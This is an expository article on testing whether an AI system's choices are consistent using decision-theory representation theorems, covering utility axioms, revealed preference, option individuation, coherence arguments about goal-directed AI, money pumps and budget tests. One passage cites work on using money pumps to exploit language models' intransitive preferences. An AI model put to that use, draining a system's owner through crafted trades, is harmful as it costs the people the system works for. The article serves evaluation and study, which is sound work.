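# Testing whether an AI system chooses consistently, and what its choices reveal about how it decides

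## What a representation theorem says about a black box

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose, given their beliefs and values. Its best-known results include representation theorems, which are proofs that an agent's choices satisfy a list of conditions, the axioms, if and only if some objective of a stated form rationalises them. An objective rationalises a set of choices when every choice in the set maximises it. The objective is usually a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for better options.

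Economists and philosophers developed these theorems with people in mind, but the proofs do not depend on how the chooser works internally. They therefore apply to a black box, a system that an observer can question but cannot look inside. The economist Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes applying them to AI systems. An evaluator gives the system a set of choice problems, records its answers and checks whether they satisfy the axioms. The evaluator needs no answer key, because the check only compares the system's choices with one another.

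Every system that maximises an objective of the theorem's stated form satisfies the axioms, so a violation rules out that kind of objective. Conversely, if a system's choices satisfy the axioms, at least one objective of that form rationalises them.

### Menus, preferences and utilities

A menu is the set of options on offer on one occasion. Choice data are a finite record of the menus a system received and what it chose from each. The running example is a travel-booking program that chooses among Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, three cities taken from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). The evaluator offers the cities two at a time, and the program picks Bangkok over Amsterdam, Cardiff over Bangkok, and Cardiff over Amsterdam.

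The evaluator infers from each pick a revealed preference that ranks the chosen city above the alternative. A preference relation collects such rankings for all pairs of options. Decision theorists usually start from weak preference. A system weakly prefers Y to X when it ranks Y at least as high as X. If it also weakly prefers X to Y, it is indifferent between them; otherwise, it strictly prefers Y.

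Economists and philosophers tend to disagree about what a preference is. On the revealed preference view, popular among economists, preferring Cardiff is simply being disposed to choose it. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, sides with the philosophers, arguing that a mere disposition to choose Cardiff cannot explain why someone chose it. He still grants that knowledge of preferences ultimately rests on observing choices. An evaluator can use "prefers" as shorthand for a pattern in the recorded choices and leave open what explains the pattern.

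The simplest representation theorem needs two axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the system weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
- **Transitivity:** if the system weakly prefers B to A and C to B, it weakly prefers C to A.

A system's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if there is a utility function u such that u(X) ≤ u(Y) exactly when the system weakly prefers Y to X.

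To prove this, we score each option by the number of options that rank no higher than it, counting itself. Cardiff scores 3, Bangkok 2 and Amsterdam 1. If Y ranks at least as high as X, then by transitivity everything that ranks no higher than X also ranks no higher than Y, so Y's score is at least as large. If Y ranks strictly above X, Y's score is larger because only Y's count includes Y. By completeness, these cases cover every pair.

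Conversely, the ordering of numbers is complete and transitive, so a relation that lacks either property has no utility function. Suppose the program had picked Amsterdam over Cardiff and made its other two choices as before. A utility function would need u(A) < u(B) < u(C) < u(A), which is impossible. With three pairs and two possible answers to each, a program that never declares a tie can produce eight different records. Six match the possible rankings of the three cities, and the other two are cycles, which no utility function fits.

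Violations of completeness are harder to detect than violations of transitivity. If a program must return one city from every menu, its preferences are automatically complete on the revealed preference view, even if it has no basis for comparing Bangkok with Cardiff and returns whichever comes first in the list.

Menus can also hold more than two options, and then choices from different menus must be consistent with one another. Bradley gives the condition in two parts. If the system would choose an option from a large menu, that option must remain a choice in any smaller menu that contains it. And if two options are both acceptable choices from a small menu, then after more options are added, either both or neither must be acceptable. Economists call this condition the weak axiom of revealed preference. When the system's choices from every possible menu are known, they satisfy the axiom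 exactly when a complete and transitive preference relation generates them. A program that picks Cardiff from all three cities but Bangkok from a menu of Bangkok and Cardiff violates the axiom.

The utilities in this theorem represent only the order of the options. The three cities could be assigned 1, 2 and 3 or, equally well, −100, 0 and 7, so averages of these numbers are meaningless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two pairs of options, one with utilities 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 preserves the order of all four options, but the second pair now has the higher average, 5 against 3. An evaluator therefore needs more than a ranking of certain outcomes to learn how a system weighs risks.

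### Lotteries: the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern filled this gap in 1944 by adding lotteries to the options. A lottery yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability, for instance Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam with probability 1/4. Its expected utility is the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem has four axioms:

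- **Completeness:** the system ranks any two lotteries.
- **Transitivity:** the ranking of lotteries has no cycles, as before.
- **Continuity:** if Bangkok ranks between Amsterdam and Cardiff, some lottery over Amsterdam and Cardiff is exactly as good as Bangkok.
- **Independence:** if the system weakly prefers Y to X, it still does so after the evaluator mixes both with the same chance of the same third option.

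A system's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the system always ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that no chance of them, however small, is worth taking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death and many of them feel they would never risk their life for $10.

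Independence has attracted more opposition, mainly because of a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. In one version there are 100 tickets. The first menu offers $2,400 for certain, or a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. The second menu offers $2,400 on 34 tickets, or $2,500 on 33 tickets, and nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain $2,400 from the first menu and the $2,500 gamble from the second. If they were maximising expected utility, the first choice would require

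u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.66 u(2400) + 0.01 u(0),

which simplifies to 0.34 u(2400) > 0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0). The second choice would require

0.33 u(2500) + 0.67 u(0) > 0.34 u(2400) + 0.66 u(0),

which simplifies to 0.33 u(2500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.34 u(2400). The two inequalities contradict each other, so no utility function fits both choices. Whether the choosers made a mistake is a separate matter. Plenty of people see nothing irrational in wanting the sure thing when there is one.

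When the axioms hold, preferences over lotteries determine the relative spacing of the options' utilities as well as their order. Suppose the booking program is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability 3/4 and Amsterdam otherwise. If we set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, then u(Bangkok) = 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we instead set u(Amsterdam) = 1 and u(Cardiff) = 5, then u(Bangkok) = 4. The second scale is four times the first plus one. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences over lotteries are related in this way, with one equal to a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, but Bangkok is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

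The freedom to choose a utility scale limits what the numbers can mean. "Cardiff is five times as good as Amsterdam" may be true on one scale but not on another. An evaluator also cannot compare utilities between systems. Even if two booking programs made identical choices over every lottery, the theorem would not give meaning to the claim that Cardiff is worth more to one of them than to the other.

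### Deriving probabilities as well: Savage's theorem

In the von Neumann–Morgenstern setting the evaluator states the probabilities. Outside casinos the chooser usually has to supply its own. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He separated states of the world, which the chooser does not control, from outcomes, which it cares about. An act assigns an outcome to each state, as in this example, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy:

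| Act | It stays dry | It rains |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | dry, hands free | soaked by rain |
| Carry the umbrella | dry, umbrella in hand | dry, umbrella in hand |

If the outcomes have utilities of 10 (dry with hands free), 8 (dry with umbrella in hand) and 0 (soaked), a chooser that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella when its probability of rain is above 0.2. If a soaking instead has a utility of −100, the chooser takes the umbrella even when it puts the chance of rain at 5%, because going without has an expected utility of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, which is less than 8. So a single decision to take the umbrella could come from a belief that rain is likely or from a strong dislike of getting wet.

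Savage gets around this by holding the prizes fixed and varying the events. If a system would rather receive a prize if it rains than the same prize if it stays dry, it treats rain as more likely than not, provided that the weather does not affect how good the prize is. Comparing bets on rain with bets on a wheel of 100 equal sectors gives a more precise probability. If a system would rather bet on rain than on 30 of the sectors, but would rather bet on 31 sectors than on rain, its probability of rain lies between 0.30 and 0.31.

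Savage's axioms make this procedure work in general. Completeness and transitivity return. The sure-thing principle does the job of independence: states in which two acts have the same outcome drop out of the comparison between them. Two more axioms keep beliefs and values apart, by requiring that the ranking of outcomes not depend on the state and that the choice of which event to bet on not depend on the prize. The last two require that the system is not indifferent among all acts, and that the states divide into events as improbable as the proof needs. If preferences satisfy all six, there is exactly one probability function, and a utility function with only its zero and unit free, such that the system ranks acts by expected utility. (The probabilities are unique only while the utilities of outcomes are the same in every state. Bradley shows that they become arbitrary once that assumption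 goes.)

The axioms guarantee that an expected utility representation exists, but Bradley, following the philosopher Patrick Suppes, notes that the last two axioms do not follow from the existence of one. A system whose world contained a single coin toss could maximise expected utility and still violate the requirement of ever finer events. The theorem also needs preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including one that no evaluator can genuinely offer, such as an act that leaves the walker soaked by rain on a dry day.

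### Every conceivable comparison, or a finite record

For the ordinal theorem, an evaluator with n options needs n(n − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, which is feasible (3 for three cities, 190 for twenty). The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers infinitely many lotteries even with only two outcomes, because the probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Savage's theorem covers preferences in what Andrews calls "every conceivable comparison".

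No finite record can confirm axioms of that sort, and no finite record can even refute some of them, such as continuity, which is Andrews's example. Suppose a system turns down a small gain that carries a one-in-ten chance of disaster, then the same gain at one in a thousand, then at one in a million. None of these refusals violates continuity, because continuity requires only that some small enough chance be acceptable, and there is always a smaller chance left to try.

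The most useful theorems for testing are about the record itself. They give a condition that a finite set of choices satisfies if and only if some utility function rationalises that set. For pairwise choices among finitely many options, with each choice counted as a strict preference, the condition is that the record contains no cycle. When it holds, the evaluator can build the utility function by hand. The evaluator gives the top number to an option that the system never rejected for another, removes that option, and repeats the process with the remaining options, using the next-highest number each time. A finite record without cycles always contains such an option, even if the evaluator never asked about some of the pairs.

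A utility function that gives every option the same number rationalises any record of choices, because every pick ties for the maximum. A test has to exclude that function somehow, and counting choices as strict does so. Afriat's theorem, which covers purchases made under a budget, instead assumes that the buyer could always improve slightly on any bundle of goods.

If the record satisfies such a condition, no further test of the same data can reject the system on that standard, as Andrews puts it. New choices could still reveal an inconsistency. For example, if the evaluator has seen the system choose only Bangkok over Amsterdam and Cardiff over Bangkok, the record has no cycle. If the system then chooses Amsterdam over Cardiff, the three choices form a cycle.

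### Two programs that make the same choices

Here are two ways to write the booking program.

```
PROGRAM 1: SCORES
  scores: Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4, Cardiff 5
  look up the score of every city on the menu
  return the city with the highest score

PROGRAM 2: RULES
  if Cardiff is on the menu, return Cardiff
  otherwise, if Bangkok is on the menu, return Bangkok
  otherwise, return Amsterdam
```

Three cities make seven possible menus. Cardiff is on four of them, and both programs return it. Two menus have Bangkok but not Cardiff, and both programs return Bangkok. The last menu has only Amsterdam. Two systems are behaviourally equivalent on a set of inputs when they give the same outputs, or the same output probabilities, for every input in the set, so the programs are behaviourally equivalent on these seven menus. They differ in their decision procedure, which is the steps a system takes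 to get from an input to a choice. The scoring program looks up numbers and compares them, while the rules program goes through a checklist and contains no scores.

The set of inputs is part of the definition. When the menu contains only Dublin, the scoring program finds no score for it and stops with an error, while the rules program returns Amsterdam, which is not on the menu.

Such pairs also occur in larger examples. The economist Mandler shows that any preference can be represented by yes-or-no criteria in a fixed order of priority. The rules program uses such criteria, checking "is it Cardiff?" before "is it Bangkok?".

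Decision theorists use the words "as if" to separate what a system chooses from how it decides. The rules program chooses as if it were comparing 1, 4 and 5, although those numbers appear nowhere in it. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way to assess the results of decision procedures, not as a procedure itself, and says that rational choosers "merely act as if they maximize subjective expected utility". A utility function describes a preference in numbers, and Bradley adds that its existence neither explains nor justifies the preference.

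How much we can infer about an agent's psychology from this "as if" description is less settled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the probabilities and utilities in Savage's theorem need not be the agent's actual beliefs and desires, and a different formula might match its psychology better. The same note still favours treating them as the real sources of the agent's preferences, because that best explains the pattern. This is a reasonable assumption for people, since we have other grounds for thinking that beliefs and desires move them. If we made the same inference about the rules program, we would credit it with scores it plainly does not contain.

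### Three questions about a black box

An evaluator therefore has three questions to keep apart.

1. **Are the choices consistent?** This asks whether any utility function, or any pair of probabilities and utilities, rationalises the record. A theorem about finite data settles it from the record alone.
2. **Which beliefs and utilities fit the choices?** There is usually more than one answer. For the booking program's three pairwise choices, any numbers will do that put Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. Choices among lotteries narrow the range.
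3. **Which decision procedure produced the choices?** On the seven menus, no choice can separate the scoring program from the rules program. The evaluator has to find an input on which they differ, such as Dublin, or look at something other than choices, such as the code.

An answer to one of these questions can be a poor guide to the others. The rules program is perfectly consistent but computes no utilities. A program that does compute scores can still be inconsistent. If the scoring program's numbers had a little random noise added on each run, it may eventually pick Bangkok over Cardiff, Amsterdam over Bangkok and Cardiff over Amsterdam.

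## Choosing the options and the axioms

Before using a theorem to determine whether a system's choices are consistent, the evaluator has to decide how to describe the options, which outputs to treat as coming from a single chooser, and which axioms the choices must satisfy. These decisions can change whether the same answers pass, so the evaluator should make them before asking the system anything.

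### How finely to describe the options

Suppose the booking program picks Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. These picks form a cycle, so no utility function over the three cities fits them. A defender of the program might object that "Amsterdam when Bangkok was available" and "Amsterdam when Cardiff was available" are different options. On that description the three menus hold six options between them:

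| Menu | Picked | Passed over |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok | Amsterdam when Bangkok was available | Bangkok when Amsterdam was available |
| Bangkok, Cardiff | Bangkok when Cardiff was available | Cardiff when Bangkok was available |
| Cardiff, Amsterdam | Cardiff when Amsterdam was available | Amsterdam when Cardiff was available |

The three menus have two options each, and no option appears on more than one menu. If we give the three options the program picked a utility of 1 and the others 0, the program maximises utility on every menu. We could do the same for any of the eight records it might have produced, so every possible record passes the test. A cycle can form only if the same options appear on more than one menu.

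Philosophers call the choice of how finely to distinguish options their individuation. Using the coarsest description can make consistent choices look inconsistent. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, gives the example of someone who can take a bus to an appointment or walk. In light traffic, the bus arrives early but requires a paid ticket, while walking is free but gets the person there a little late. Suppose a system walks, and then takes the bus on a day when tickets are free. An evaluator who recorded only arrival times would see it choose "a little late" over "early" and then "early" over "a little late", which looks inconsistent only because the record omits the fare.

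Sometimes we also have to include the menu in the description of each option. Suppose the fares are $100 to Amsterdam, $150 to Cardiff and $900 to Bangkok, and the customer's travel policy forbids booking the most expensive option available. The program books Cardiff when all three cities are available, but books Amsterdam when only Amsterdam and Cardiff are. If we describe the options by city alone, these choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference.

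The record becomes consistent if we also label each option by whether it is the most expensive on its menu. "Cardiff, not most expensive" then ranks above Amsterdam, which ranks above "Cardiff, most expensive". This description can still be tested, unlike the six-option one. On the full menu, the program chose Cardiff (not most expensive) over Bangkok (most expensive). If it booked Bangkok from a menu of just Bangkok and Cardiff, it would reverse its choice between the same two labelled options, and no utility function would fit.

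### Utility functions over whole histories

In the limiting case, each complete history is a separate option. A history is everything a system observes and does from start to finish, and a policy is a rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and done so far. With options this fine-grained, every policy maximises some utility function, such as the one that assigns 1 to the history the policy produces and 0 to every other history. For example, a machine that only twitches maximises the function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that any observed behaviour is consistent with a utility function that ranks the actual history above all others.

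The AI researcher Rohin Shah used a version of this construction against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument starts from the idea that a very capable system will not make exploitable mistakes that people can spot. It will therefore look like a maximiser of expected utility, and so, the argument goes, it will pursue goals in dangerous ways. Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, replies that the last step does not follow, because every policy is a maximiser of something. His utility function is

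U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step, and any other policy scores less, as long as the system can't end its own run. If it can, another policy may score more. Suppose a run lasts at most ten steps, and the policy is to shut down at the first step but to work at any later step if the system is still running. It scores 1 in total. A policy that works at the first step scores 0 there, then follows the original policy for the other nine steps and scores 9. We can avoid this by giving a single utility to the whole history, which is 1 if every action is the one the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. If chance affects what happens, several histories can have a utility of 1.

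In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) use the same idea to show that some reward function, a numerical score that a system is trained to maximise, would produce the behaviour its users intend. They reward only the histories in which the system behaves well, so a suitable reward function exists as long as there is at least one such history. Like Shah's, the proof is short because a function over whole histories can single out any behaviour. It does not show how to find the function.

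Shah also notes that most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern lotteries. In a deterministic world, the axioms require only that preferences over outcomes be transitive, and an observer who sees one history happen can always satisfy that requirement by ranking that history first.

The philosophers Susan Hurley and John Broome had already argued that the axioms rule nothing out unless something limits how outcomes can be redescribed. Filipović's *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* examines attempts to defend axioms such as transitivity against counterexamples by describing outcomes in more detail, and discusses Broome's warning about doing so. Many philosophers think that rationality requires our preferences to be consistent but does not tell us what to prefer. Broome concluded that this position is unstable, because transitivity has no force until we judge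 which differences between outcomes could justify preferring one to the other.

### How to keep the test from becoming empty

The most direct remedy is for the evaluator to list in advance the features that will count, such as the city, the fare and the date, and to treat two options as the same whenever they agree on all of them. This makes it possible again for a system to fail the test, but whether it fails depends on the list. Bradley thinks decision makers should be free to represent a decision problem as they see fit, and a system might treat a feature that the evaluator left out as relevant.

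An evaluator can handle that possibility with a second round of testing. If someone explains away a violation by adding a feature, the new description should predict choices that nobody has collected yet. For example, the rule against booking the most expensive option predicts that the program will switch from Amsterdam to Cardiff if Amsterdam's fare rises to $200, while the description "Amsterdam when Bangkok was available" predicts nothing about any other menu.

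A stricter proposal makes utility depend only on the final state. This excludes the function that rewards a particular series of twitches, but it also excludes values that many people would want a system to have. A booking program might get a customer to Cardiff at the same price whether or not it asked for consent. A utility function over final states assigns both cases the same utility unless the state includes a record of whether the program asked.

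Others suggest requiring utility functions to be simple, which works well to exclude those that merely copy out the choices. A ranking of 20 cities is a list of 20 names, and it predicts all 190 pairwise choices. The menu-dependent description needs 380 entries to cover the same 190 choices, so it is longer than the record it is supposed to explain. A ranking is also very unlikely to fit by accident, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible rankings of 20 cities but about 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ possible records.

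It works less well against simple policies, because "1 if the machine always twitches, 0 otherwise" is a very short utility function. We could instead require the utility function to be shorter than a direct description of the behaviour. The twitching machine would fail that test, because "always twitch" is at least as short. But the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so the evaluator has to choose the language in advance too.

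Some writers argue that realistic systems will care about outcomes anyway. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a post replying to Shah, accepts his argument as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between satisfying the axioms and pursuing goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah, arguing that there is pressure towards behaviour that consistently makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. One plausible source of this pressure is training. If developers score a system on its results, training will tend to remove policies that waste resources by repeatedly returning to where they started. That is a good reason to start with outcome-based descriptions when testing such a system, but it depends on a claim about how training works, which an evaluator cannot infer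 from the theorem or the choice data.

### What counts as one chooser

The axioms apply to the choices of a single agent. It is usually clear which choices belong to one person, but the same language model can answer as a lawyer in one conversation and as a travel agent in the next. Suppose one prompt casts a model as a budget traveller who ranks Amsterdam above Bangkok above Cardiff, and another casts it as a food lover who ranks Bangkok above Cardiff above Amsterdam. If the evaluator asks the budget traveller about Amsterdam and Bangkok, and the food lover about the other two pairs, the model chooses Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff, and Cardiff over Amsterdam. These choices form a cycle, although each role is consistent on its own.

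Andrews therefore recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions, such as a forecaster who assesses weather probabilities, and testing consistency within that role. He says it is not clear that different roles should give consistent probabilities, and he suggests the same approach for preferences.

This seems right as a default, although consistency across roles sometimes matters. Suppose a company uses one model as both its buying agent and its selling agent. If the selling agent sells an item for $8 and the buying agent pays $10 for the same item, a trader can buy from one, sell to the other, and make $2 each time. The company would want to know about that, even if each role passed its own test. On the other hand, an evaluator who treats every prompt as a new chooser has only one choice from each, and so can't find any inconsistency.

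Role is only one of the settings that define the chooser. Studies that Andrews reviews suggest that several of them matter:

- **Model version:** Hagendorff and colleagues (2023) found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models than in earlier ones.
- **Reasoning:** Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and substantially fewer in models that generated extra reasoning text before answering.
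- **Role prompt:** Wen (2025) found that giving a model a specialist persona, such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert", substantially reduced its consistency when it chose goods under a budget.

Sampling temperature also affects how often a model's choices form a cycle. A language model assigns scores to possible continuations of a text, and the temperature controls how often it outputs one that does not have the top score. With two possible answers whose scores differ by d, standard sampling at temperature T returns the higher-scoring one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d/T)). If the scores are 2 for Amsterdam, 1 for Bangkok and 0 for Cardiff on every menu, then at a temperature of 1 the model picks Amsterdam over Bangkok 73% of the time, Bangkok over Cardiff 73% of the time, and Cardiff over Amsterdam 12% of the time. The chance that one round of three questions produces this cycle is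 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.12, or about 6%. The opposite cycle is equally likely, so about 13% of rounds contain a cycle. At a temperature of 0.5, about 3% do, and at zero, none do.

The underlying scores are the same in all three cases. An evaluator who wants to know whether these scores form a ranking can set the temperature to zero or repeat each question many times. But if users will use the system at a temperature of 1, the 13% describes how the product behaves for them.

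Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether the system remembers its earlier answers. Asking each question in a fresh conversation keeps earlier answers from influencing later ones, but it also prevents the system from following a plan that spans several choices. As we will see, the ability to follow such a plan affects whether a system with incomplete preferences can be made to lose money.

### The money pump and transitivity

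The standard argument that a system's preferences should be transitive is that cycles can cost it money. Suppose the program with the earlier cycle of preferences starts with Amsterdam and would pay 1 to act on each preference.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amsterdam | Cardiff | 1 |
| 2 | Cardiff | Bangkok | 2 |
| 3 | Bangkok | Amsterdam | 3 |

It prefers what it receives in each trade to what it gives up, yet it ends with Amsterdam minus 3. The trader can then start again. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the system but together are certain to leave it worse off. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* makes the same argument with pizza toppings, and points out that the argument does not favour any topping, since a system with any consistent ranking would refuse to pay to end up with the topping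 it started with.

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns of a serious flaw in the simple form of the argument, which appears when we consider the trades as a sequence. Suppose the program knows all three offers in advance, and that refusing any of them ends the trading. If it made the second trade, it would go on to make the third and finish with Amsterdam minus 3. It prefers Cardiff minus 1 to that, so it stops after the first trade. It has then paid 1 for something it prefers to what it started with, which is not a sure loss.

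A different sequence catches a program that looks ahead:

```
Stage 1: take Amsterdam minus 1, or go on
Stage 2: take Bangkok, or go on
Stage 3: take Cardiff or Amsterdam
```

We can work backwards again. At stage 3 the program would take Cardiff, because it prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. At stage 2 it is therefore choosing between Bangkok and Cardiff, and it would take Bangkok. So at stage 1 it is choosing between Amsterdam minus 1 and Bangkok. It takes Amsterdam minus 1, although it could have had Amsterdam without paying by going on twice. To avoid the loss, it would have to plan to take Amsterdam at stage 3 and then keep to that plan even though it prefers Cardiff.

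The conclusion still depends on how we describe the outcomes. If the system values going round the circle itself at more than 3, it has bought something it wanted. That defence is weak when the system trades for someone else, because the owner ends up with the same ticket and less money. Money pumps are also a practical danger, and Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that showed how to use them to exploit language models' intransitive preferences. Economists use the amount a trader could extract as a measure of inconsistency.

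A second objection to cycles does not involve a trader. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that preferences that are not complete and transitive do not support the choice of a most preferred outcome. With the cycle above, whichever city the program chooses from all three, it prefers one of the other two.

### Whether to demand completeness

A system's preferences are incomplete when it has a preferential gap between two options, meaning that it ranks neither at least as high as the other. A gap is easy to confuse with indifference, since a system might choose arbitrarily in both cases.

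The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap by making one option slightly better. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it. But someone who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with an extra dollar. If so, the person has a preferential gap, because the dollar improves the egg without making them prefer it to the album.

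Gaps can mislead an evaluator who counts every pick as a strict preference. Suppose a program has a gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok that remains even if Amsterdam comes with a $1 fee. When forced to choose, the program may pick Amsterdam with the fee over Bangkok one time, and Bangkok over Amsterdam without the fee another time. It also prefers Amsterdam without the fee to Amsterdam with it. The evaluator would then record a cycle that isn't in the program's preferences. The evaluator can reduce this risk by allowing "no preference" as an answer, or by repeating the questions and counting only the picks the program makes reliably.

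Gaps might be exploitable, as cycles are. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for them, which Johan Gustafsson discusses in his 2022 book on money pumps. At the first choice, the program can keep Amsterdam or move on. If it moves on, it can take Bangkok, or take Amsterdam and pay the $1 fee. It might move on, since it does not prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok, and then take Amsterdam with the fee, since it does not prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam with the fee. It would end up $1 worse off than if it had kept Amsterdam at the first choice.

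Thornley points out that the program could avoid this result by never choosing an option that is strictly worse, by its own preferences, than one it has already turned down. After turning down Amsterdam, it would take Bangkok, and doing so goes against none of its preferences. In the stage 3 plan above, by contrast, the program would have to act against a strict preference.

His proof that the policy never requires this in the basic case assumes that the system's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which choices are coming, and that it can predict what it will choose later. Suppose the system turns down X and then chooses between Y and Z, where Y is worse than X. The policy requires it to take Z, which would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then Z would also be worse than X. Both options would be worse than X, so a system that looked ahead would have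 taken X.

Thornley argues that no theorem proves that an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or risk a needless loss, though writing on AI safety often claims otherwise. Losses do not appear in the von Neumann–Morgenstern and Savage theorems. Dutch book arguments, which concern bets that lose money whatever happens, constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which people also cite, does concern policies that some other policy beats, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

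A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *There are no coherence theorems* calls the title plainly wrong and says Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness and against other possible ways of establishing coherence arguments. Part of this dispute is about what deserves to be called a coherence theorem, which makes no difference to an evaluator. The rest is partly about who bears the burden of proof. Thornley has shown that a system with gaps in its preferences can protect itself under his assumptions, but not that real systems with such gaps will follow the policy that protects them.

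That depends partly on memory, because a system cannot avoid options worse than those it has turned down unless it knows what it turned down. If each trade happens in a fresh conversation, a trader could get the system to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok in one and Bangkok for Amsterdam with the fee in the next. A system with complete and transitive preferences would refuse at least one of these trades even without memory. So the case for requiring completeness is good for a trading system with no memory, and weaker for one that keeps a reliable record of its earlier choices.

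Thornley adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so giving up completeness weakens the case for the other axioms too. A system with cyclic preferences is still vulnerable to a money pump, because the three-stage sequence above needs only three strict preferences and works even if the system has gaps in its preferences elsewhere.

Bradley thinks completeness is too strong a requirement for people. Surely, he writes, we are not required to have opinions about everything. He instead bases his approach to imprecise beliefs and values on preferences that someone could coherently extend. This gives an evaluator who is testing rankings a workable weaker standard. The system may leave some pairs unranked, as long as its rankings could be extended to a complete and transitive ranking without reversing any of them.

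### Choosing a standard

Requiring expected utility raises a similar problem. Many people prefer betting at known odds to betting at unknown ones, whichever side of the bet they take. No single set of probabilities fits this preference, called ambiguity aversion, so it violates subjective expected utility. But it may be reasonable because, as Bradley notes, we are often too unsure of things to assign probabilities to them at all. An evaluator who requires a cautious system to satisfy subjective expected utility may therefore be penalising its caution, and should explain why that standard suits the job.

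The available data also limit the choice of axioms. Andrews matches three kinds of data (stated probabilities, purchases under a budget, and portfolios whose payoffs depend on what happens) with theorems that apply to finite records. The table adds the other standards discussed so far.

| Standard | Data it needs | Behaviour it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A ranking that may have gaps | Choices among recurring options, with "no preference" allowed or each question repeated | Cycles of strict preference |
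| A complete ranking | Choices among recurring options, including slightly improved versions of them | Cycles, reversals between menus, and gaps that a small improvement does not close |
| Utility maximisation under a budget | Bundles of goods chosen at varying prices and incomes | Cycles of revealed preference that contain a strict step |
| Coherent probabilities | Stated probabilities for logically related events | Probabilities that allow a Dutch book |
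| Expected utility with stated probabilities | Choices between lotteries over recurring outcomes | The Allais choices, as well as cycles |
| Subjective expected utility, with a utility function that is never risk-seeking | Portfolios chosen at varying prices, with payoffs that depend on the state of the world | Choices that no single set of probabilities and such a utility function fit, including some that are ambiguity-averse |
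| Utility over whole histories | Any record | Nothing |

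## Testing choices made under budgets

Economists have long used spending to test whether people choose consistently, and the same test works on an AI system. A budget makes each choice informative, because a buyer who spends $10 on one combination of goods turns down every other combination that $10 would have bought. Changing the prices changes which combinations are affordable, and a later purchase can conflict with an earlier one.

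Suppose a purchasing program has $10 to spend on coffee and tea. Coffee costs $2 a packet and tea costs $1, and the program buys four packets of coffee and two of tea. We can write the prices as (2, 1) and the bundle as (4, 2). On the next occasion the prices are (1, 2), and the program spends $10 on (2, 4). Each time, it could have bought the other bundle for $8. At the first prices, (2, 4) would have cost 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = $8, and at the second prices, (4, 2) would also have cost $8.

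### GARP and Afriat's theorem

A purchase directly reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any bundle that would have cost the same or less. The preference is strict if the other bundle would have cost less, because of the earlier assumption that the buyer could improve slightly on any bundle. If the cheaper bundle had been just as good, the buyer could have used the leftover money to get something better than both.

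If one purchase reveals a preference for X over Y, and another reveals a preference for Y over Z, then together they indirectly reveal a preference for X over Z. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) says that if purchases reveal a preference for X over Y, directly or through a chain, no purchase may directly reveal a strict preference for Y over X. The coffee and tea purchases violate GARP because they reveal opposite strict preferences.

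Suppose instead that the program had bought (2, 6) at the first prices and (6, 2) at the second. Each bundle also cost $10 when the program bought it, but $14 at the other prices. The program could not afford either bundle when it bought the other, so the purchases reveal no preference between them and GARP holds.

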